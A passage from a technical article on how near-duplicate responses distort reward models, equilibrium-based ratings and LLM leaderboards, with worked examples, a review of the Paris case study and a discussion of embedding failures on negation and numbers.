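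Two exact copies of $c$ perform identically against every opponent, so the lottery can divide the 42.5% between them in any way without changing the shares of $a$ and $b$. But if the new version is a near-duplicate that every annotator scores 0.05 higher than $c$, it wins 51.2% of comparisons with $c$ and does slightly better than $c$ against $a$ and $b$, so $c$ loses its whole share.

| Dataset | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | New version of $c$ |
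|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original three responses | 42.5% | 15.1% | 42.5% | |
| With an exact copy | 42.5% | 15.1% | 42.5% in total | |
| With a slightly better version | 41.6% | 15.9% | 0% | 42.5% |

The total for the two versions hardly changes, which is what matters for $a$ and $b$. But the lottery can change suddenly when responses tie. If annotators are indifferent between $x$ and $y$, every mixture of the two is an equilibrium. Adding a near-duplicate of $x$ that is even slightly better than both gives it all the probability and leaves $y$ with none.

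A developer who uses the lottery also gives up a single best answer. In the three-type example, a response drawn from the lottery has an average annotator score of 2.30, compared with 2.53 for $a$.

### Learning an equilibrium from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback extends this idea to language models. Developers first train a model to predict which of two responses an annotator would choose, without scoring each response separately. They then train the language model against itself, favoring answers that the first model predicts annotators would prefer to its other answers.

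A model that predicts the win rate of each pair directly can represent a preference cycle, because its predictions don't have to follow from one set of scores. With enough data and a flexible enough network, it can match the win rates of a mixed population, so there are no errors for duplicates to amplify. The network can also make predictions for responses that no annotator has seen. In practice it will fit common pairs better than rare ones, and duplicates could still affect its errors.

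The usual penalty for departing from the original language model brings back some dependence on copies. Let $\mu$ be the distribution of answers before training and $\tau$ the strength of the penalty. If the penalty is $\tau$ times the KL divergence from $\mu$, the equilibrium distribution $\pi$ satisfies

$$\pi(x) \propto \mu(x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{P(x \succ \pi)}{\tau}\right),$$

where $P(x \succ \pi)$ is the chance that $x$ beats an answer drawn from $\pi$. Take $\tau = 0.1$ and let $\mu$ give every response in the three-type example the same probability. Adding a copy of $c$ then lowers the share of $a$ from 43.5% to 31.3% and raises the combined share of $c$ from 28.7% to 39.9%.

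This happens because two of the four equally likely answers are now versions of $c$. If the original model instead splits its usual probability for $c$ between two wordings, the equilibrium shares stay the same. Copies added only to the comparison data also leave $\mu$ unchanged.

Equilibrium learning is less convenient than a reward model when a developer wants to choose the best of several answers. A reward model can rank 16 candidates with 16 scores, but a pairwise model has 120 pairs to compare, and its predictions may contain a cycle with no clear winner.

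### Nash averaging and deviation ratings

The problem of duplicates came up earlier in the evaluation of AI agents. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi et al., 2018) proposed Nash averaging because collections of agents and tasks contain many that do "basically the same job". The method finds an equilibrium of a game like the one above and rates each agent by its average result against the equilibrium mixture. If there are several equilibria, it uses the most evenly spread one, which has the highest entropy.

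In the three-type example, Nash averaging gives $a$, $b$ and $c$ the same rating, since each wins half the time against the mixture. A copy of $c$ gets that rating too and changes nothing, but the method resists the copy here only because it rates all the responses equally.

Marris and colleagues describe Nash averaging as invariant to clones, which is true if the equilibrium is unique but not always otherwise. Suppose that noise-free annotators rank three responses as follows:

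| Share of annotators | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $x$ | $y$ | $z$ |
| 10% | $y$ | $x$ | $z$ |
| 40% | $y$ | $z$ | $x$ |
| 10% | $x$ | $z$ | $y$ |

Then $x$ and $y$ tie, while $z$ wins 40% of the time against $x$ and 10% against $y$. Any mixture of $x$ and $y$ is an equilibrium. The most even one gives each a half, so $z$ wins 25% of the time against it. If we add an exact copy of $x$, the most even equilibrium gives a third each to $x$, its copy and $y$, and $z$'s win rate rises to 30%.

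Marris and colleagues propose deviation ratings, which avoid this. The ratings start from coarse correlated equilibria, a wider class of equilibria in which a coordinator draws a choice for every player at once. A strategy's deviation gain is the average amount a player would gain by always using that strategy instead of following the coordinator. In an equilibrium, no deviation gain is above zero.

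The algorithm chooses the coordinator's distribution in rounds:

1. Find the distribution that makes the largest deviation gain as small as possible.
2. Fix the gains that cannot go any lower, and use them as the ratings of their strategies.
3. Repeat for the remaining strategies, keeping the fixed gains as they are.

Each round is a linear program that fixes at least one rating, so there are at most as many rounds as strategies. The total computing time is therefore polynomial in the size of the payoff table.

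Marris and colleagues prove that exact copies never change these ratings. Copying a strategy adds a constraint identical to an existing one, which has no effect. It also gives the coordinator new choices, but these only divide probability between the copy and the original, so the deviation gains can take the same values as before. Repeating a value in a list does not change the list's maximum or minimum, although adding copies does change an evenly spread distribution.

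For $z$, the algorithm picks the equilibrium where $z$ gains least, which is the one that puts all the weight on $y$. The table gives the results as win rates.

| Dataset | $z$, Nash averaging | $z$, deviation rating |
|---|---|---|
| $x$, $y$ and $z$ | 25% | 10% |
| With an exact copy of $x$ | 30% | 10% |
| With a slightly better near-duplicate of $x$ | about 40% | about 40% |

The last row shows that neither method is robust to near-duplicates. The new response beats both $x$ and $y$ by a tiny margin, so the only equilibrium puts all the weight on it. The rating of $z$ jumps no matter how close the new response is to $x$. The first row also contradicts Marris and colleagues' claim that the two methods differ only by a constant for two players with opposite interests. Their proof treats the choice between equilibria as unimportant because they all have the same value. But a response outside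 the equilibrium, such as $z$, can do better against one equilibrium than against another.

Outside such ties, a small change in win rates causes only a small change in the ratings. But large collections of similar models can contain many near-ties, where a slightly better copy may change the ratings a lot.

Marris and colleagues designed deviation ratings for games with more than two players. To rate language models, they let two players each choose a model and a third choose a task. The payoff for each of the first two players is their model's score on the task minus the other model's score. The third player's payoff is the size of that difference, so the equilibrium favours tasks that separate models. On August 2024 data from LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks, GPT-4o tied for first place with Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and each of the four was particularly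 good at a different task.

The calculation requires a score for every model on every task. Chatbot Arena compares only two models on each prompt, so Marris and colleagues used LiveBench instead. The ratings also don't cover any model or response that is not in the table.

Invariance to copies of tasks has further drawbacks. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out that Nash averaging may judge agents on just a few tasks even when there is plenty of data. Users also can't give an important kind of task more influence by including more examples of it, as Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge of their method. The effect on a ranking can be large. In Marris and colleagues' test on 20 entries for Atari games, human players rose from 18th place under simple averaging to seventh under the three-player ratings.

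### Numerical ratings built on Schulze's rule

Schulze's rule orders the responses but doesn't measure the gaps between them in the ranking. Camps, Mora and Saumell (2009) add numbers to this order in *A continuous rating method for preferential voting. The complete case*. For each pair of responses, they take the strength of the best chain in one direction minus the strength of the best chain in the other. In the three-type example, this margin is 0.090 for every pair, in favour of the response that Schulze's rule ranks higher.

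They then adjust the margins to be consistent with the order. The margin between two neighbours in the order becomes the smallest margin between any response at or above the upper one and any at or below the lower one. For responses further apart, it becomes the largest of the neighbouring margins between them. Finally, they turn the adjusted margins into an average rank for each response, where 1 is the best possible.

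A companion paper by Camps and colleagues, *Fraction-like ratings from preferential voting* (2010), turns the adjusted margins into shares of a whole, such as a budget, using Zermelo's 1929 method, the standard fit without a penalty. Without the adjustment, Zermelo's method can give a majority's favourite a smaller share than another option. In one of the paper's examples, 10 of 18 voters rank $a$ first, but the method gives 38.7% to $b$ and 30.3% to $a$. After the adjustment, $a$ gets 32.3% and $b$ gets 28.8%.

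The next table applies both calculations to the three-type example.

| | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | Copy of $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank, no copy | 1.91 | 2.00 | 2.09 | |
| Average rank, with copy | 2.37 | 2.46 | 2.59 | 2.59 |
| Share, no copy | 37.4% | 33.2% | 29.4% | |
| Share, with copy | 28.5% | 26.0% | 22.7% | 22.7% |

The order stays $a, b, c$, as Camps and colleagues prove it must, but the gap between the Bradley–Terry–Luce scores of $a$ and $b$ falls from 0.12 to 0.09. Someone who divided a budget by these shares would give $c$ and its copy 45% together, up from 29% for $c$ alone. Their theorems cover clone consistency only for the ranking. For the shares, the theorems also require a condition on options whose share is zero.

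The average-rank paper defines clones as responses with equal win rates against every other response. This definition requires no embedding and suits pairwise data better than Tideman's, which is based on adjacent rankings.

Camps and colleagues also prove that the ratings change continuously with the win rates, which extends the result for exact clones to near-duplicates. A close enough near-duplicate has almost the same win rates as an exact copy, so it leads to almost the same ratings for every response. Any two of the other responses whose ratings differ therefore keep their order. This is an advantage over deviation ratings for a developer who needs only an order, but it does not meet Procaccia and colleagues' requirement, because the ratings themselves still shift.

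The other drawbacks are the same as those of Schulze's rule. The average-rank version requires every voter to have compared every pair, but the version with shares allows missing comparisons. Neither version can rate a new response.

### Modelling the disagreement

A model that gives each response more than one score might match every win rate in a mixed population. Whether the resulting ranking resists copies depends on how the developer turns those scores into a ranking.

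Multidimensional Elo, which Balduzzi and colleagues also proposed, separates the results into a part that a single score can represent and a cyclic part. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* notes that it can still be manipulated by adding copies of agents. The three-type example shows how this can happen if the score is a response's average log-odds against all opponents, including itself. Without the copy, the averages are 0.12 for $a$, 0 for $b$ and −0.12 for $c$. With the copy, they are 0.04, 0.14 and −0.09, so $b$ overtakes $a$ even though the full model matches every win rate.

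Fitting a separate set of scores for each type of annotator addresses the cause of the distortion. If the model recovers the three types in the example, it predicts every win rate correctly, and a copy of $c$ gets the same scores as $c$ for every type. Averaging the scores over the population then puts $a$ ahead of $b$ by 0.23, with or without the copy. Near-duplicates don't distort the ranking either. Networks that learn each type's scores can also score new responses.

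The types are hard to recover from anonymous comparisons. With $T$ types and $m$ responses, the model has $T(m-1)$ score gaps and $T-1$ population shares to estimate, or $Tm - 1$ unknowns, from $m(m-1)/2$ win rates. With three types, three responses give three win rates for eight unknowns, and the win rates outnumber the unknowns only with seven or more responses. Copies do not count toward the seven because their win rates repeat existing ones.

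Having enough win rates is necessary but may not be sufficient. Procaccia and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues (2022), whose results on identifying mixtures of ranking models require sufficiently many alternatives.

Knowing which comparisons came from the same person makes the task much easier. Suppose an annotator in the three-type example compares each of the three pairs once. The answers have an 82% chance of exactly matching the ranking of the annotator's own type. An annotator of either other type is 1,000 times less likely to give those answers. Real types would rarely differ so sharply, so separating them would take more comparisons per person. Many datasets, including the one from Chatbot Arena, have too few per person.

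The developer must also choose the number of types. A model with too few types again fails to fit some win rates, and copies can change which errors matter most. If there are too many, different mixtures may fit the data equally well but imply different average scores.

### Clustering and balanced sampling

A developer can also change the data and keep the standard fit. Procaccia and colleagues suggest clustering responses by common features into "meta-alternatives" before fitting. This helps when each response appears in only one comparison, because a cluster has more comparisons than a single response.

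Procaccia and colleagues observe that two clusters can still be near-duplicates of each other. New copies can also change a cluster's win rates, as they do when an analyst merges responses within a threshold. A new response gets a score only if the developer can assign it to a cluster.

Clustering usually relies on an embedding, but win rates could replace it. Two responses that tie with each other and have the same win rates against all others are equivalent to copies in the standard fit, even if their texts differ. This approach needs a lot of data, because detecting a difference of five percentage points between two win rates near 50% takes about 800 comparisons for each.

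Balanced sampling is applied earlier, when the developer chooses which pairs to show annotators. The developer first draws a group and then a response from that group, instead of drawing uniformly from all responses. In the three-type example with a copy of $c$, the groups are $a$, $b$ and the two versions of $c$. Each version of $c$ then has a 1/6 probability of being drawn, while $a$ and $b$ keep 1/3 each.

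Drawing each response $x$ with probability $w(x)$ gives nearly the same result as the weighted fit. The pair $x, y$ then appears in proportion to $w(x)w(y)$, the factor by which the weighted fit multiplies that pair's term. A standard fit on the raw counts therefore includes the weights automatically, except in the penalty. Adding a copy leaves the average win rates unchanged. A reward network trained on the balanced data can score new responses as usual.

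The method handles near-duplicates only if the developer can group them before collecting the comparisons. The developer may be able to do this without an embedding by grouping responses according to how they were made, for example with one group for each language model. But this can separate nearly identical answers written by different developers' models, and group together very different answers written by the same model.

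Balancing an existing dataset means discarding comparisons. If all pairs in the example with one copy have the same number of comparisons, the developer can keep all those between $a$ and $b$, half of those between $a$ or $b$ and a version of $c$, and a quarter of those between the two versions of $c$. That is 54% of the data. With nine versions of $c$, only about 6% would remain. Weighting the comparisons avoids this loss, so balanced sampling makes more sense when collecting new data than when using an existing dataset.

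## How much does the problem matter in real data?

No one appears to have measured how much near-duplicates distort reward models trained on human preferences. Procaccia and colleagues ran the only test of the weighted fit on text, a small study that recreated the three-type example with simulated annotators. Language models give similar answers to the same question, though researchers dispute how similar. The best evidence from human votes comes from leaderboards, where including or leaving out one family of models moves others by up to four places. Developers may gain more by entering several variants and keeping the best, but similarity weighting doesn't solve that separate problem.

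### The Paris case study

Procaccia and colleagues trained reward models to score answers to one question, "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the answers and also played the annotators. Each answer focused on romance, art or food, and the annotators came in three types:

| Topic | Type 1 (40%) | Type 2 (30%) | Type 3 (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | really like | mildly interested | very uninterested |
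| Art | mildly interested | very uninterested | really like |
| Food | very uninterested | really like | mildly interested |

These are the preferences of the three-type example, with romance as $a$, art as $b$ and food as $c$.

For each comparison in the first dataset, the researchers drew two topics at random, possibly the same one twice, and had the model write a new description for each. They then drew an annotator type and asked the model, playing that type, which description it preferred. They made the second dataset the same way but added "restaurants" to the list of topics. Descriptions of restaurants resemble descriptions of food, so the new topic acts as a copy of food and raises food's share of the dataset from a third to a half. Each dataset has 1,000 comparisons and therefore 2,000 descriptions.

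An OpenAI embedding model turned each description into a vector. The researchers reduced the vectors to 1,500 coordinates with principal component analysis (PCA), which centres the data and rotates them so that the first coordinates capture the most variation. They then trained small neural networks with two layers and 32 hidden units to predict the choices from the vectors, and averaged the results over 20 training runs.

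With the standard fit, romance had the highest average reward in the first dataset and art had the highest in the second. With the weighted fit, the average rewards of the three topics hardly changed between the datasets.

The theory predicts the standard fit's reversal. If the simulated annotators always follow their instructions, romance beats art 70% of the time, art beats food 70% of the time, and food beats romance 60% of the time. The average win rates are then 53.3% for romance, 50% for art and 46.7% for food. Adding restaurants changes these averages to 50% for romance, 55% for art and 47.5% for food. The study shows that the reversal can also happen in a neural network trained on text, even when each response appears in only one comparison.

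### What the design leaves open

The study can't show how often the problem occurs, because Procaccia and colleagues chose preferences that would produce it. They acknowledge this and add that ordinary answers to "Describe Paris" might not divide so sharply into topics. The study also used only one question and one model in both roles, so it provides little evidence about human annotators, whose tastes may not form a cycle.

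The datasets are also smaller than they seem, which weakens Procaccia and colleagues' argument that they are large enough to rule out chance as the only explanation. A third of the comparisons in the first dataset are between two descriptions on the same topic, which leaves about 222 for each pair of different topics. If annotators follow their instructions exactly, romance leads art by 3.3 percentage points in average win rate, with a standard error of about 2.5 points, so art would come out ahead by chance in about one such dataset in ten. In the second dataset, art leads by 5 points with a standard error of about 3, so romance would come out ahead about one time in twenty. Averaging over 20 training runs reduces the randomness from training, but not from the data if every run uses the same two datasets. Repeating the whole experiment with new comparisons would be a better check.

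The case study also goes beyond the robustness theorem, which assumes a very close copy and exact win rates. It adds hundreds of new descriptions to a broad topic, and these need not be close to any particular description of food. The weighted fit keeps romance first only if the combined weight of food and restaurants stays below 40%, which the theorem doesn't guarantee.

### Voronoi weights in 1,500 dimensions

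For the main result, Procaccia and colleagues used the 1,500-dimensional unit cube as the space $S$ and estimated the weights from 100,000 random points in it. If the cube's coordinates run from 0 to 1, a typical point lies $\sqrt{1500/3}$, or about 22, units from the origin. OpenAI's embeddings have length 1, and centring them usually makes them shorter. The descriptions therefore cluster near one corner of the cube, far from almost all the sampled points.

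This affects which description is nearest. The squared distance between a point $z$ and a description $x$ is

$$\lVert z - x\rVert^2 = \lVert z\rVert^2 - 2\,z\cdot x + \lVert x\rVert^2 .$$

The first term is the same for every description, so the nearest description has the largest value of $z \cdot x - \lVert x\rVert^2/2$. Since the coordinates of $z$ average one half, $z \cdot x$ equals half the sum of the coordinates of $x$, plus a random part that depends on the point drawn.

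Let $L$ be the typical length of a description's vector. PCA makes the coordinates uncorrelated, so half their sum has a standard deviation of about $0.5L$ across descriptions, compared with about $0.29L$ for the random part. A description's weight may therefore depend more on whether its vector points towards the middle of the cube than on how many similar descriptions the dataset contains. That direction is partly arbitrary, because PCA doesn't determine which end of each axis is positive. Reversing an axis could change the weights without changing any distance between descriptions.

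The effect could be large. Suppose the descriptions' vectors all have the same length and point in unrelated directions. By a rough calculation, a few dozen of the 2,000 descriptions would then hold about 90% of the weight, and about one in ten would receive any of the 100,000 points. A comparison counts only if both descriptions have some weight, so about one comparison in a hundred would affect the fit. The weighted rewards might look stable partly because the network had learned little from either dataset.

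Descriptions of the same city are related, so these figures are only indicative. The problem would also be much smaller if the cube were centred on the origin. The points would still be about 11 units away, but no direction would have such a built-in advantage. Procaccia and colleagues could resolve the question by reporting how the weights were distributed, especially each topic's total weight.

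Each dataset had its own PCA, so the same description can have different coordinates in the two datasets. As a result, the cube can cover different directions relative to the texts. The theorem, however, assumes that $S$ and the embeddings stay fixed when someone adds a near-duplicate.

The unit cube may contain many points that don't correspond to reasonable answers, so Procaccia and colleagues also tried a space of vectors whose coordinates are all within a factor of two of observed ones. Romance again had the highest reward in both datasets. If each coordinate can come from a different description, this second space is roughly a box around the origin, so it avoids the cube's bias towards one corner. Most of its points would still be several times farther from the origin than the descriptions are. The second result is more convincing than the first, but it uses the same simulated preferences.

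### How similar are language models' answers?

Several studies suggest that language models often produce near-duplicates of their own answers and of one another's. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models open-ended questions and collected 50 answers per question from each. For each question, they looked at groups of the 50 most similar answers. These came from about eight models on average, and from more than ten for some questions, whereas all 50 would come from one model if every model had its own style and ideas. Different models sometimes produced identical passages.

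Jiang and colleagues' best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. They reported that the answers formed two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute that description in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They collected 750 time metaphors from 15 newer models and had a language model label what each compared time to. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the answers, sculptors in 18.4% and weavers in 13.6%, and an answer could contain more than one comparison. In the original answers that Jiang and colleagues shared with them, rivers appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%. So the answers had one dominant idea and many rare ones. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tested.

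One dominant idea is as much of a concern for a preference model as two. If annotators compared nine time metaphors drawn from these models, about seven would mention a river, so the average win rate of any other metaphor would depend mostly on how it did against river metaphors. The share of river metaphors is far above the 42.5% at which copies changed the winner in the three-type example, but whether they would change a ranking here depends on how annotators disagree.

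Schaeffer and colleagues also question how Jiang and colleagues measured similarity. Jiang and colleagues used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. They compared answers to the same prompt with a baseline of answers to different prompts, and the baseline's median similarity was only about 0.11. But answers to the same prompt share a subject and a format, which makes them similar even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured the similarity of answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas. The median was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of pairs exceeded 0.8, the main threshold for calling two answers alike.

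Some of the effect remained, because Jiang and colleagues' pairs of answers to the same prompt exceeded a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers, so we can't tell from these figures whether people would give more varied ones.

Two answers with a similarity of 0.8 are also much too far apart to count as near-duplicates in the robustness results. For embeddings of length 1, the distance between two texts is $\sqrt{2 - 2c}$, where $c$ is their cosine similarity, so a similarity of 0.8 corresponds to a distance of 0.63. If annotators' scores satisfy the continuity assumption with $K = 5$, an annotator's scores for two such answers could differ by as much as 3.2, enough to turn an even chance into a win rate of 96%. In the three-type example, the same assumption guaranteed a change of winner only for copies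 within a distance of 0.038, or a similarity above 0.999. Counting pairs above 0.8 therefore does not measure how many near-duplicates a dataset contains.

These studies also measure what models write when asked the same question many times. But a preference dataset often has only two answers to a question, and developers may choose answers from different models or discard repetitive ones. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied. To estimate the distortion in a real reward model, one would need to know how often each kind of answer is compared with the others and how annotators disagree about them. Procaccia and colleagues left the frequency of near-duplicates in practice to future research.

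### How copies change other models' ranks

Leaderboards have more suitable data, because annotators compare the same models many times. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested how far a developer could raise a model's rank by adding copies of another developer's model. They used a public dataset of about 100,000 human votes on 55 models from Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard later renamed LMArena and then Arena. For each target model, they found the model whose copies would raise the target's rank the most, added up to ten copies of it, and gave each copy the same results as the original.

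The largest gain was by one model that rose from 19th place to fourth, and most models gained one to seven places. The copies repeated existing results, so no copy could do better than its original by luck, and the gains came entirely from changes in how much each opponent counted.

These gains probably overstate what real copies would achieve, because real copies would collect their own votes. The 55 models form 1,485 pairs with an average of only about 67 votes each, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about six percentage points. If the target's win rate against a model was high by chance, repeating that model's results ten times would repeat the error. Fleisig and colleagues also chose the best of more than 50 candidates for each target, which favours lucky results.

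Fleisig and colleagues then looked for the same effect among the models already on the leaderboard. They fitted the scores with and without each family of models, such as all the Claude models, and compared the order of the remaining models. Including a family moved some of the remaining models up or down by up to four places. The Claude family had the widest effect, probably because its strongest model was in 14,000 comparisons, 4,000 more than any model outside the family.

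Including or removing a family also changes the number of votes, which can move ranks by chance. To check for this, Fleisig and colleagues removed equal numbers of random votes. Random removal explained some of the movement, but the ChatGPT, LLaMA and Command-R families moved some models further. In a similar test with single models, 42% of the models ranked at least one place higher when one other model was present. For 38% of models, the effect was larger than in any of five random removals. Five trials are too few to show how unusual a result is, especially when many different models could be removed.

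This is the closest available evidence of the problem in human data. It shows that the order of two models can depend on which others are present, but it doesn't isolate the effect of near-duplicates, since models in one family can differ greatly in quality. It also doesn't separate the effect of disagreement among voters from that of unequal numbers of comparisons. A shift of a few places can reflect only a tiny change in score. Fleisig and colleagues found that models were easiest to move when several others scored slightly higher.

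There appears to be no test of similarity weighting on human votes, on leaderboards or elsewhere. Halpern and colleagues present the weighted fit in their 2026 survey as a theoretical result. The nearest relative with a test on human data is a reweighted Bradley–Terry fit that Fleisig and colleagues propose. They rank the models by head-to-head results and multiply the wins of the model at rank $r$ by

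$$w = (1-\beta) + \frac{\beta}{r},$$

where $\beta$ between 0 and 1 controls how strongly the rank matters. At $\beta = 0$, this is the standard fit.

On the Chatbot Arena data, this reduced the largest gain from added copies from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81. The weights depend on a model's rank, not on its similarity to other models. At $\beta = 1$, the top model and an exact copy of it would take the top two ranks, and the lower one would still have a weight of one half. Two copies of a mediocre model would each have a small weight, but so would two very different models at the same ranks. The method therefore limits the influence of weak models more than that of duplicates.

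### Picking the best of several entries

A developer who enters several versions of a model also has more chances to come first, because each version gets its own votes and the developer can advertise whichever does best. Hays and colleagues call this the "lottery ticket" effect, to distinguish it from the effect of a new competitor on everyone else. If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five identical copies instead, its chance rises to 5/14, or about 36%.

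In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) showed that luck can separate identical models on Chatbot Arena. They submitted copies of the same model, and one finished several places above another, as Hays and colleagues report. The confidence intervals of the copies' scores overlapped, so the published uncertainty was consistent with the copies being equal, but readers could not see this from the ranks alone.

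Singh and colleagues focused mainly on private testing, in which a developer tests several variants on the leaderboard and publishes only the best. In their simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. A model that leads another by 50 points on the leaderboard wins about 57% of their comparisons. When Hays and colleagues wrote their paper in 2026, the first-ranked model won 58% of comparisons with the 20th, so a 50-point gain would have closed most of the gap between them.

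Much of that gain probably reflects real differences between variants. The best of 20 normally distributed scores is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 50 points implies a standard deviation of about 27. With 3,000 votes per variant, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 6 points and a gain of about 12. The rest would have to come from some variants being better than others, and publishing the best one would then give users a better model. The advantage may still be unfair if only some developers can test privately.

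The leaderboard's operators published a response to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, and Fleisig and colleagues say the extent of the paper's concerns is debated. Hays and colleagues point out that a variant that was merely lucky in private testing loses its advantage if the leaderboard discards the private votes and collects new ones after release. A developer can still benefit from luck by publishing several variants at once.

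Hays and colleagues estimated the size of this benefit by simulating votes from a Bradley–Terry–Luce model, treating the scores that Arena published on 1 January 2026 as the true ones. Some models gained seven or more places when their developer added a single copy and counted the better of the two results. The gains were largest on specialised leaderboards such as coding, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair of models. They were much smaller on the main text leaderboard, which has more votes.

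The simulations also separate the two effects, and luck accounted for most of the benefit from copies. Hays and colleagues propose a rule, You-Rank-We-Rank, that requires each developer to rank its own models before the votes come in. A model's final score is the lowest fitted score among that model and those its developer ranked above it, so a lucky copy cannot finish above a model its developer ranked higher. With accurate developer rankings, the average gain from copies fell to about zero, though a few models still gained around two places. Hays and colleagues attribute those gains to the copies' effect on the other scores.

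The simulated voters in that comparison all shared one set of scores, so it leaves out the distortion that similarity weighting is meant to correct. Voters on a real leaderboard disagree, so the effect on other models could be larger there.

Similarity weighting also would not remove the lottery-ticket effect, since each near-duplicate still gets its own score from its own votes. A developer with five copies would still have five chances of a lucky result. Pooling the copies' votes would remove the extra chances, but only if the leaderboard's operators could identify the copies, and Hays and colleagues expect developers to disguise them if they can gain from it.

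## When is it wrong to discount similar responses?

Discounting similar responses is a mistake if the similarity measure misses a difference that decides annotators' choices, such as a wrong dose, or if the number of copies reflects what users will see. Even where neither applies, the weights depend on how the developer lays out the space of responses, and unequal weights make the fitted rewards less precise. A developer can reduce these problems, but still has to decide what the average win rate should measure, because the preference data don't determine this.

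### Small edits that reverse a preference

The robustness theorem assumes that annotators score close texts almost equally, but a one-word edit can break that assumption. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) audited programs that compare embeddings to check whether a rewritten text keeps its meaning. One edit changed an instruction to withhold a study drug from participants with chest tightness into an instruction to administer it, yet the two instructions had a cosine similarity of 0.96.

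For embeddings of length 1, this similarity corresponds to a distance of 0.28. If an annotator picks the safe instruction 99% of the time, the scores differ by ln 99, or 4.6, so the constant $K$ in the continuity assumption must be at least 4.6/0.28, or about 16. The closest altered text in Frias's audit had a similarity of 0.9997, a distance of about 0.024. An equally strong preference at that distance would require a $K$ of about 190.

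Such a large $K$ makes the guarantees nearly useless. At a distance of 0.01, a $K$ of 5 limits the difference in win rates to 1.25 percentage points, but a $K$ of 190 allows a difference of 47.5 points. In the earlier example on the unit square, the weighted fit met a tolerance of 0.06 for every near-duplicate within about 0.002 of $c$. With $K = 190$, that distance shrinks to about 0.0001.

One program in the audit approved all 56 texts whose meaning had changed. It also approved all 15 faithful rewrites, so its threshold was too loose. Even the best threshold would have classified only 57% of texts correctly, averaged over the two kinds of text, compared with 50% for guessing. Changed quantities and weakened obligations ("must" to "should") were among the hardest edits to detect.

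Reversing a sentence's meaning usually takes a word or two, while a faithful paraphrase may replace most of the words, so the reversal can look more similar to the original than the paraphrase does. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) tests the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". Eight of nine embedding models rated the headline closer to its negation than to a paraphrase, and the ninth rated them equally close. This example is worse than average. Among the pairs that people rated most similar, the paraphrase was closer than the negation about 77% of the time.

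Length may make the problem worse, since one word is a smaller part of a long text. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two versions of a long sentence about grants differ only by the words "very well" and have a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of them raises the similarity to 0.98.

Embeddings also represent numbers poorly. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, tested 13 embedding models on questions such as who owns over 15% of a company. Each question had two answers that differed only in a number, such as 20% and 5%. The models placed the correct answer closer to the question in 54% of cases on average, barely above chance. The model that Procaccia and colleagues used in the Paris study scored 53% on the main version of the test. This evidence is less direct than Frias's, because a model could place the two answers far apart and still put the wrong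 one closer to the question.

### What a missed difference does to the fit

The weighted fit can give different rewards to a true answer and a nearly identical false one. Each response's reward depends on its own win rates, so the false answer can share weight with the true one and still rank last. A reward model that takes the text as input can also learn the difference. This would have been much harder for the networks in the Paris study, whose only input was the embeddings.

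Discounting can still lower the rank of other responses. In the three-type example, suppose each response has a weight of 1/3 and we add a version of $a$ with a wrong date. Its embedding is almost the same as that of $a$, but annotators almost always choose any other response over it. As we saw with the unit square, the original may keep only 6% of the pair's combined weight. In that case $b$ overtakes $a$, with a weighted average win rate of 70.0% against 68.7%.

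This happens because the false version takes weight from $a$. Response $a$ does better than $b$ against versions of $a$, so it loses part of its advantage when weight moves to the false version, against which both do equally well. In the standard fit, $a$ would have stayed first. An equal split of the weight would also have kept it ahead, but only by 0.7 percentage points.

Weighting also discounts the comparisons that teach a reward model about small errors. If a program and its corrected version each get half the weight of a single response, the comparison between them counts a quarter as much as one between two programs without near-duplicates. A developer who collected such pairs on purpose would not want them discounted.

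### Other ways to measure similarity

A better embedding would help. Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that changed about the same amount of wording. The best two of nine embedding setups scored a random paraphrase as more similar than a random reversal in 79% to 90% of cases, although each comparison used only ten pairs of each kind. The setup in the audited program performed at about chance level.

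Developers can also train embeddings to notice such edits. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports that further training on synthetic examples greatly improves results on negation while keeping performance on general benchmarks comparable. Cao leaves the embedding model unchanged and gives more weight to the coordinates that best separate negations from paraphrases. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) finds that training for this kind of sensitivity can make embeddings less useful for general search. A developer who needs the embeddings only to set weights might accept worse search performance.

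Another option is to compare responses by a reward model's internal representation of them, since reward models learn from annotators' choices. *RewardBench 2* (2025) suggests that reward models are good at spotting factual errors that a language model was told to insert, but worse at spotting errors that arise naturally. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) found that changing the numbers in a maths question shifted the scores of solutions more than cutting or shuffling the question did.

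But reward models also react to edits that should make no difference. *reWordBench* (2025) tested ten reward models on such edits. Adding quotation marks changed accuracy by at most four percentage points, but *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) summarizes the benchmark's overall finding as large drops under minor edits. A reward model trained on a dataset full of copies may also have learned the distortion that the weights are meant to remove.

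A more cautious rule would let two responses share weight only if their embeddings are close and their win rates are similar. The version of $a$ with the wrong date would then keep its own weight. The rule needs many comparisons of each response, which chatbot training rarely provides.

### Dependence on the space and its units

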